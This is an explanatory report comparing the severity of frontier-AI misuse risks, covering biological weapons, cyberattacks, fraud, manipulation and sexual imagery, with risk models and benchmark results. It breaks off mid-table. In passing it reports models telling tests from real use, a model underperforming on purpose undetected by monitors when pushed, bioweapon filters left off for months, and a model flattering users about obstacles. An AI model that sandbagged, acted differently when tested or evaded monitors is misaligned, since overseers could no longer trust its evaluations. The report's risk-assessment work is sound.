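# How severe are the different misuse risks of frontier AI? Biological weapons compared with cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation and social harms

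## What misuse is and how its severity can be compared

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a person or group deliberately uses it to cause harm. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and, when connected to software tools, carry out tasks. A thief can ask one to write a convincing email from a victim's bank, a hacker can have it search a program for flaws, and a would-be terrorist can ask it why a laboratory culture keeps dying. These crimes existed before AI, and people disagree about how much AI adds to each of them and which additions matter most.

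Intent separates misuse from other AI harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who is mainly responsible. In misuse, the system may work exactly as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it. In misalignment, the humans mean well but the system pursues something else. An ordinary accident, such as a chatbot giving a wrong drug dose, involves no hostile intent. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, separates attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Engineers can reduce an error rate through testing, but an attacker will study the fix and try something else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that misuse is almost by definition designed to avoid detection, which partly explains why the evidence on it is thin.

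Harm to a willing user is also separate from misuse when nobody intends it. For example, someone who grows dependent on a companion chatbot may suffer badly. The taxonomy used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts such overreliance in its own category. If a swindler exploits the user's trust in the chatbot, however, the case becomes misuse.

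### The kinds of misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the closest thing to a standard classification of AI risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advisers from more than 30 countries, using evidence published before December 2025. It divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that result from widespread deployment across society. It lists four kinds of malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.

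These headings are a little too coarse for comparing severity. They group fraud with sexual imagery, although the victims and remedies differ. They also leave out conventional violence and state surveillance, because they cover only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The taxonomy in the expert survey includes both, but it groups surveillance with disinformation, and cyberattacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If an expert ranks that last group high, readers can't tell whether the concern is cyberattacks or biological weapons. Using seven categories avoids most of these problems.

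| Kind of misuse | What it includes | Evidence at the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help with obtaining, making or spreading pathogens, toxins or poisonous chemicals | Models match or beat experts on many knowledge tests; how far materials and laboratory work still hold people back is uncertain |
| Cyber operations | Finding software flaws, writing malicious code, break-ins, ransom | Strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI; unclear whether attacks have grown in scale or severity because of it |
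| Fraud | Scams, cloned voices, impersonation, extortion | Well-documented cases; little systematic data on frequency or losses |
| Manipulation | Deceptive campaigns to change what a public believes or does (influence operations), and manipulation of individuals | Many experiments in which AI changed people's beliefs; limited evidence of widespread or effective use outside them |
| Sexual imagery and harassment | Sexual images of real people made or shared without consent, child sexual abuse material, bullying | Documented serious harm, mostly to women and girls; poor data on prevalence |
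| Violence and conventional weapons | Help with planning attacks or with guns, explosives and autonomous weapons | No separate assessment |
| Surveillance and repression | Tracking, censoring or intimidating opponents and minorities | No separate assessment |

### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Criminals could already learn from search engines, textbooks and one another before chatbots existed. An estimate of what AI adds therefore needs a baseline, which is the harm or success rate expected without the AI system, usually with internet access alone. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Marginal risk is the risk AI adds on top of the baseline.

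Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain fraud in one year using only the internet, and 20 of them succeed, each stealing $10,000. The baseline is a 2% success rate and a $200,000 loss. If the same 1,000 people had a chatbot and 30 succeeded, the uplift would be one percentage point, or 50% in relative terms. Losses would be $300,000, making the marginal loss $100,000. If the chatbot's availability also led another 500 people to try, with the same 3% success rate, 45 people would succeed in total. The marginal loss would then be $250,000, although the uplift per person would be the same.

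A trial that gives volunteers a chatbot measures uplift, but it doesn't count the people whom AI would prompt to try in the first place. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that if AI makes a difficult laboratory task look achievable, more groups may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Six of seven earlier misuse studies left this analysis incomplete.

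In one of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of openly available models low because attackers and defenders had long used automated tools and nobody had shown malicious users succeeding with the new models. In the other, sexual imagery, they judged the marginal risk considerable because anyone could adapt an image model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the adapted model, and many such models ran on a laptop or phone.

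The verdict on software flaws has not lasted. It rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift much as models improved. By July 2026, Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, called AI models very effective at finding and exploiting flaws and judged that the situation favoured attackers. Estimates of marginal risk need a date because they can change as models improve.

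An estimate of the risk a model adds also needs a stated baseline. A new model may add a lot compared with the internet alone but almost nothing compared with last month's model. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound over successive releases. If each of ten models raises a success rate by a tenth over its predecessor's, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools.

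### Several meanings of "severity"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Severity in this sense is how bad the harm is if it happens. In debates about AI, people also use the word more broadly, and those who seem to disagree about facts are sometimes just measuring different things.

Some people use "severity" to mean the worst case, the largest harm that could plausibly follow. Others mean average yearly harm, which weights each outcome by its probability. A count of victims doesn't measure how much each one loses. Harms also differ in reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo them, and in speed of recovery, which is how long the repair takes. Who bears the loss matters too, since losing $1,000 is far more serious for a pensioner than for a bank.

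Biological weapons have an unusually severe worst case because some pathogens spread from person to person. Sandbrink thought their risks might exceed those of chemical weapons for the same reason. Biological weapons are the standard example of tail risk, a small chance of a harm so large that it can account for most of the average harm.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that AI-assisted bioterrorism has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, while AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers kill 2,000 people every year. Bioterrorism is 500 times worse in the worst case, but its yearly average is lower, at 1,000 deaths against 2,000. If its chance were 1 in 200, its average would be 5,000 deaths and it would rank first on both measures. Ten years without an attack would do little to show which chance is right, because the probability of such a decade is about 99% in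 the first case and 95% in the second. The ranking by yearly average therefore depends on a number that observation cannot supply, which is why researchers also build numerical models of expected harm.

The ranking of two harms can depend on how severity is measured, even when nothing about them is uncertain. Suppose a gang locks a company's servers and costs it $5 million, while a student uses a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, on 40 classmates. The first is far worse in money, and the second may cause no measurable financial loss. But the second directly targets more people, and it is probably also harder to reverse. A company with offline backups can rebuild its systems, often within weeks, and may have insurance. For synthetic media, the recovery measures that Bengio and colleagues list are corrections and notices telling people that the content is fake.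 These help against a forged political speech but do much less for a humiliated teenager, who cannot recall the copies and whose classmates may have known from the start that the picture was fake.

An analyst can measure all these harms on one scale, in dollars or in years of life lost. The ranking then depends mostly on how the analyst weighs a death against a stolen pension or a fake nude, which is a moral judgement that more data will not settle.

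### Which model, and in whose hands

Sandbrink distinguishes two AI technologies used in biology. LLMs explain, plan and troubleshoot. Biological design tools are specialized models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Sandbrink argued that LLMs would mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools would increase the maximum harm that people already skilled enough to use them could cause.

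The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons, illustrates the first half of the argument. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols, yet could not turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one. Sandbrink thought that tailored advice from an AI laboratory assistant might have made the difference. This is a conjecture about a failure that had several causes, and Sandbrink acknowledged in 2023 that most of these risks were still speculative. Written advice may not convey tacit laboratory skills, such as the feel of handling a pipette. A design tool would have helped the cult little, because its members could not carry out the work they already had instructions for.

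The two technologies have since moved closer together, as LLM-based agents can now operate specialized biological tools through an ordinary chat interface. Sandbrink worried most about this combination of a higher ceiling of harm and wider access. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much these agents help novices compared with experts. Major LLM developers use safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, but a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

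How a developer releases a model matters for every category of misuse. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, run them privately and modify them, including by training the refusals away, and no one can recall the copies. According to Rescorla, the most capable models were all closed as of July 2026, and the best open-weight models, which came from Chinese developers, had historically trailed them by about six months to a year. A safeguard on a closed model therefore only delays a determined attacker, perhaps not for very long.

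How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can recognise bad answers. Specialists tend to gain speed and breadth. States may gain least in relative terms because they start with the most, but a small improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more than a large one to a lone amateur. An uplift figure is therefore of very little use without a description of the people tested.

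### What kinds of evidence exist

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help someone do, a potentially dangerous task. They work well for hacking, where a model either breaks into the test system or fails, and for biological knowledge, where exam questions have right answers. They add little on fraud or sexual imagery, because models can clearly write phishing emails and produce fake nudes. A model that scores well also might not do as well outside the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

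Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who do not, which makes them the most direct measure of what AI adds. They are most needed in biology but also hardest to run there, because weapons treaties and security laws constrain researchers. Researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. In some studies, people handle physical materials in a wet lab, while others are done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different designs.

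Persuasion is far easier to study. Researchers ask thousands of people for their opinion, show them a message or let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. So manipulation has some of the best experimental evidence of any category. But the experiments make persuasion easier than it is in practice, because participants have agreed to pay attention, while a real propagandist must first get people's attention.

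Companies also publish reports of the abuse they catch on their own services. These reports provide evidence about cyber operations and influence campaigns, including those of state-linked groups, but they miss what people do privately with open-weight models. Loss records and victim surveys document harm that has already happened from fraud, cybercrime and sexual imagery. However, many victims are too embarrassed to report it, and it is seldom clear from a loss figure whether the criminal needed AI.

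None of these records can measure a catastrophe that has not occurred. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, says that governments need evidence to make good policy but may lose the chance to prevent harm if they wait for clear proof. Expert rankings and forecasts can cover any category of misuse, including events without precedent, and assessments of the worst biological cases rely heavily on them. But they are still opinions, and their usefulness depends on how finely the survey divides the risks.

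All of these methods work poorly for violence and surveillance. A person planning a shooting may ask a chatbot only a few questions, each innocent on its own. A government that uses AI to track dissidents can run its own models, where no company can see how they are used, and it will not report this use to the police.

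## Models of how access to AI turns into harm

A chatbot that knows virology does no harm until someone decides to misuse it, gets past its safeguards and completes the rest of the work. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the hazard (a capable model) from the event (the release of a pathogen, say) and the consequence (mass injury and death). Capability evaluations cover only the hazard. To estimate the rest, researchers multiply four quantities:

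Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Because the factors multiply, expected harm would roughly double if AI raised each of them by 20%. The chance of success is usually a product too, since an attacker has to complete several steps in a row. With five steps, raising the chance of success at each one from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from about 33% to 59%.

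### Which factor AI changes

A fraudster has to find targets, contact them, win their trust, get them to pay and move the money out of reach. AI makes it easy to find and contact targets, so it mainly increases the number of attempts. Fluent text and cloned voices can also make each attempt more likely to succeed, and a convincing imitation of a company's chief executive can increase the sum stolen. AI probably helps least with moving the money.

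An influence operation needs material, accounts to post it from, a real audience and some effect on what that audience believes or does. AI multiplies the material but doesn't give people more time to read it. The formula works worst here because "harm per success" has no obvious unit, and nobody knows how much harm one changed opinion does.

In a cyberattack, the intruder finds a way in, gains control, often spreads through the network, and then steals, locks or destroys something. AI can plausibly affect all four factors, depending on the attack.

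A biological attacker has to obtain or make an agent and release it, and the worst outcomes also require the agent to spread from person to person. Very few people try, so the number of attempts each attacker makes hardly matters. Chatbots would mostly change how many people could succeed, while biological design tools might increase the harm from each successful attack, as Sandbrink argued.

### The record before AI

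There are almost no past biological attacks to use as a baseline. Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax, and its best-known attack, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical nerve agent, sarin. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Swiss life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) cited those letters as the only large-scale misuse of research in their field up to then.

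Terrorists have sought chemical and biological weapons but achieved less than they wanted. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that in 2001 American forces in Afghanistan found al-Qaeda laboratories for chemical and biological agents and plans to make nerve agents. States have also struggled. Eukaryote Writes Blog, summarising a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes that spent heavily and produced little of military use. Two reasons were that secrecy kept managers from checking results and that hands-on skills were hard to pass on.

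If bioterrorism is rare because it is hard, AI could remove much of what protects us, but it changes little if hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits. The known cases fit either explanation. Al-Qaeda wanted to attack but lacked the skill, the anthrax sender apparently had both the intent and the skill, and a handful of cases can't show how many skilled people would attack if they could.

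Cyberattacks have left a much fuller record. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, a data-destroying worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, and the WannaCry worm about $1 billion. Both worms used powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Both attacks came within two months of the leak, which suggests that the lack of such powerful exploits had been the main obstacle.

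There is also good evidence that people are willing to release computer worms. Individual hackers did so regularly between 1998 and 2005, whereas there has been no similar period in which individuals regularly released biological weapons. Halstead and Righetti think better security later made releasing worms too difficult for individual hackers.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in the formula. It models nine kinds of attack, with attackers ranging from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable states (level 5). It measures harm as expected yearly losses in dollars, leaving out deaths and distress.

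| Attack | Attacker level | Expected loss with late-2025 AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | 1 | Largest relative rise |
| Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Rise |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Fall |
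| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage against a state target | 5 | Fall |

The team based the baseline on incident data and reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step included.

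To connect AI capability to the steps, they then chose two hacking benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, they asked experts to estimate its value if the attacker had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence level, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. A single attack, ransomware against a small company, required 50 such estimates from each person. That exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the method by SaferAI, the organisation behind the project.

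For the other eight attacks, an LLM replaced the panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. In a test on the small-company attack, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The overall increase in risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the LLM's.

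"Current" AI in this study means the best models of about October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Access to this AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine attacks. The team also modelled "saturated" AI, able to solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated risk was significantly higher than with current AI. In the attack on large infrastructure, for instance, current models could not help much with sophisticated exploits, according to the simulated experts, but saturated AI probably could.

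No single factor explained the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected criminals to run into limits on infrastructure and a greater risk of arrest. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The models suggested some movement towards larger infrastructure sites, but did not clearly show ransomware gangs moving to larger companies.

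Phishing rose most because the simulated experts reasoned that AI models could already write personal emails and collect information about recipients. The modelled attack also has few steps. The amateur phisher never has to move through a company's network, so no harder technical step later on limits the benefit of better writing. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither benchmark tests deception, and no human panel estimated this attack, so the finding is only an LLM's estimate of how much LLMs help with phishing. The increase is also a multiple of the baseline, so phishing may add less in dollar losses than an attack with a smaller multiple but a larger baseline loss.

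The two decreases are even less reliable. The simulated experts' answers did include the possibility that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how the answers expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculated the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. For example, a hypothetical loss with a lowest value of $0, a best guess of $10 million and a highest value of $100 million has a mean of about $23 million. Lowering only the highest value, to $20 million, reduces the mean to $10 million. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, so expected losses could fall even when the best guess barely changed.

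In nearly all the models, uncertainty grew with AI capability. The human experts also put more weight on extreme losses as the hypothetical AI improved, but the simulated experts did not. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything a model is capable of and that defences stay as they are. They exclude entirely new kinds of attack and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a similar network of probabilities for phishing but includes countermeasures. The "current" results are also dated. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

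### Models of biological attack

In biology, the equivalent question is who could complete every step in the chain. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, assumed that a few actors are very powerful, most are weak, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. In their model, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

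An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10 state programmes each have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and 1,000 amateurs each have a 30% chance. Over six steps, the programmes would produce about 5 successes and the amateurs fewer than 1. Over three steps, the programmes would produce about 7 and the amateurs about 27. An AI system that handled three of the six steps would therefore make the threat larger and make amateurs, rather than state programmes, its main source.

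This depends on the steps being about equally hard. If one step is much harder than the rest, it limits the overall chance of success. An amateur with a one-in-a-million chance of completing that step has at best a one-in-a-million chance of completing them all, however well AI explains the others. In a reply, Montague (2023) stresses that one such step might overturn the conclusion about which actors are the greatest threat. The dispute over hands-on laboratory skill matters so much because that skill could be such a step, and trials have only begun to measure it.

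*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk in a narrower case, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. Righetti considers an AI system that enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of people who could engineer such a virus would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the difference at roughly $100 billion.

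In this estimate, the pool of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes the newcomers would be less inclined to attack than the small group of trained laboratory biologists. Righetti assumes that about 0.06 in a million science graduates with AI would try in a given year. If the true rate were ten times lower, the risk would be ten times lower too, and no survey could find people that rare. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

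Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its threat model mostly in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates known weapons in the hands of small groups with modest resources from new weapons made by better-equipped teams. It gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because even rare attempts could mean large expected harm. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to kill on that scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on scarce materials than on knowledge, so the company leaves them out. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty. It cites Righetti for its view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, so the two assessments are not independent.

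In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons, though not above "low", as the blog rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It could raise the rating even if nothing about terrorists or laboratory work had changed. Murray and colleagues suggest that later risk models include a separate factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

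### Whether the tail makes biology worst

Suppose, with invented figures, that fraud costs $20 billion a year and AI adds 5%, or $1 billion. Suppose also that a biological attack that kills 10 million people has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, and that AI doubles that chance. The added 0.01 percentage points come to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, that is $10 billion, ten times the added fraud. But if the chance without AI were 0.001%, doubling it would add only 100 expected deaths a year, or $1 billion, and the two harms would be equal.

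The ranking again depends on a number that nobody has measured. Even a century without an attack would be little evidence for one baseline over the other, because that outcome is at least 99% likely under both.

The argument for putting biology first starts from the harm one successful attack could do, since a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. COVID-19 caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and had cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, according to research that Anthropic cites. The lost output is about 1,400 times the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack. Counting lost output alone, a 1-in-1,400 chance each year of a pandemic that size has the same expected cost as one NotPetya every year.

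Cyberattacks could also cause rare, extreme harm, but the published worst cases are smaller. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of the 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, could have caused about $100 billion of damage. WannaCry had an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. To do $100 billion of damage through the US power grid, an attacker would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week, according to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

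Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object to letting nightmare scenarios drive policy on unconventional weapons. Their objection also applies to ranking risks by expected harm, because any scenario can come first if its imagined death toll is large enough and nobody can show that its probability is zero.

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of four factors is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about nine. If all four err in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81. Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's post, argued that it would be better to ask experts directly about total damage. The formula also leaves out feedback, such as more criminals adopting a profitable attack or companies spending more on security as losses grow. Experts may also agree on every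 narrow question but reject the model that combines their answers.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give only a total may be picturing different attacks. Splitting up the estimate also shows where they disagree. SaferAI conceded that its models treat the factors as independent, hold defences fixed and have not yet been tested against real incidents. Its main precedent is the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, from 1975. The American regulator partly rejected that study in 1979, but the study had correctly found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the danger. The Three Mile Island accident began with such events the same year.

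The precedent is more useful for cyber models than for biological ones. Pump and valve failures and attempts to break into companies happen often enough that they can be counted, but attempts to start an epidemic are too rare.

Halstead and Righetti used both methods for worms. They assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop top-grade exploits within three months. Their step-by-step model implied an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year, and answers to direct questions about the total implied a three- to fivefold increase in risk. The 17 to 21 people in each survey round broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about how capable mid-level attackers are and how willing states would be. They had all received a draft of the report, which may explain some of their agreement.

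The worm estimate is 10 to 100 times smaller than Righetti's $100 billion for biology, which gives some support for ranking biology first. But the two figures share an author, and the AI capabilities they assume may arrive at different times. At the low end of Righetti's range, AI-assisted epidemics would kill about 1,200 people a year on average, a loss valued at about $10 billion, which matches the top of the worm estimate.

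These totals can't settle a close ranking, but they can show what someone who ranks fraud above biology on expected harm has to believe. In the invented example, they have to believe that AI adds less than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the attack. The historical record is too short to show whether the added chance is above or below that.

### Defence and recovery

The harm from each successful attack depends on what defenders can do after it begins. A bank can sometimes freeze or reverse a fraudulent payment if it acts before the thief moves the money on. When it can't, a refund still shifts the loss from an individual victim to a company.

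Software makers can fix a flaw for everyone who installs the patch. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used two months before the attack, and the worm spread among those who had not installed it. AI may weaken this defence. The research group CleverHans describes a worm that uses an LLM to work out a different way into each machine, so patching one flaw does not stop it. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The median respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey thought a four-month head start for vetted defenders would reduce the risk from worms, although several doubted that four months was long enough.

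Recovering from a biological attack is harder than recovering from a cyberattack. A company can restore its files from a backup, but a vaccine can't help people who have already died. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and factories then had to make billions of doses. Anthropic considers robust defences harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyberattacks, and notes that there may be little warning. Much of the protection therefore has to come before an attack, through measures such as police work and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

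Banks and security teams also get constant practice, because they deal with fraud and intrusions every day. With a pandemic weapon, the first successful attack could cause most of the harm, so early detection matters a great deal. If infections double every week and doctors recognise the outbreak ten weeks sooner, they start responding when there are about a thousandth as many cases.

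## Tests of AI systems in biological and chemical design

AI can widen the pool of people capable of a biological attack only if the models contain enough knowledge to help. Developers and outside testers check this by giving models problems with known answers, at first about laboratory work and more recently about designing proteins and genomes. Even a very good score does not show whether an attacker could use the model's help in a laboratory.

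### Troubleshooting experiments

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, because working out why is a large part of laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's abilities and safeguards, describes how the test was written and is scored. Virologists who had doctorates, or were close to finishing them, wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

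This marking makes guessing nearly useless. A random guess gets a question with four statements right one time in 16, and a question with ten statements right about one time in 1,000. The marking also turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, while someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 57%.

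Those two scores are close to the actual scores of human experts and the newest models. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the biology chapter by Bengio and colleagues. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 56%.

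Scores have hardly moved since the spring. Anthropic reports 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 58% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Disputed answers to some questions may cap the score, or newer models may have no more knowledge of virology than their predecessors. Small gaps between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its testing software, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The number of questions also varies. OpenAI uses 322, whereas the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no image.

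The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out an attack. In its questions, a virologist has also already noticed the problem and written down the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed culture may not know what to tell the chatbot.

OpenAI uses the VCT alongside three other troubleshooting tests. The expert mark in the table is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, except for the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

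| Test | Questions | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra did worse than the experts on published protocols but better on unpublished ones. A model that mostly repeated its training data would be expected to show the opposite pattern. The two tests used different groups of experts (19 people in one and 12 in the other), which may partly explain the difference. The result on tacit knowledge depends entirely on how refusals are counted, because Astra refused or only partly answered about a quarter of the questions.

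Testers can score refusals in three ways. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and refuses ten. Its score is 50% if refusals count as mistakes, 56% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as correct. OpenAI publishes both the 50% and 60% kinds of score, while SecureBio leaves refusals out, which gave Astra 58% on the VCT. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training, since Astra refuses more biology questions than earlier models did.

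A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected by its monitors when testers pushed it to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of biological and other unconventional weapons.

Longer tasks come closer to what an attacker would need. In two of Anthropic's, the model plans a complex process for acquiring a virus from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. But when experts worked with the model on open-ended plans, they found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. The model told users that practical obstacles were no problem, then readily changed its plan when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more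 of these errors, while others carried them forward. High scores on separate questions may overstate what a novice could do with the model, because the novice has to notice the mistakes.

### What biological design tools can do

Biological design tools work with sequences and structures instead of conversation. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Other tools propose sequences for a shape or function the user wants. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA much as LLMs learn from text, and can estimate how plausible a stretch of DNA is or generate a new one.

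In 2025, King and colleagues used genome models to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was the first time anyone had used generative AI to design a whole genome that worked. Although the team started from one of the smallest and best-studied viruses known, about 95% of the designs failed. The team could identify the working designs only by building them and testing them on bacteria.

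A tool that writes a plausible genome may not be able to predict what the resulting virus would do. OpenAI's newest design tests measure this kind of prediction. They use unpublished laboratory measurements, so a model can't have memorised the answers. For each test, OpenAI set a provisional score above which it would start to worry that the model could help experts create new biological threats. The scores below are the best from Astra and a version of it trained to refuse less.

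| What the model has to predict | Best score | Level of concern |
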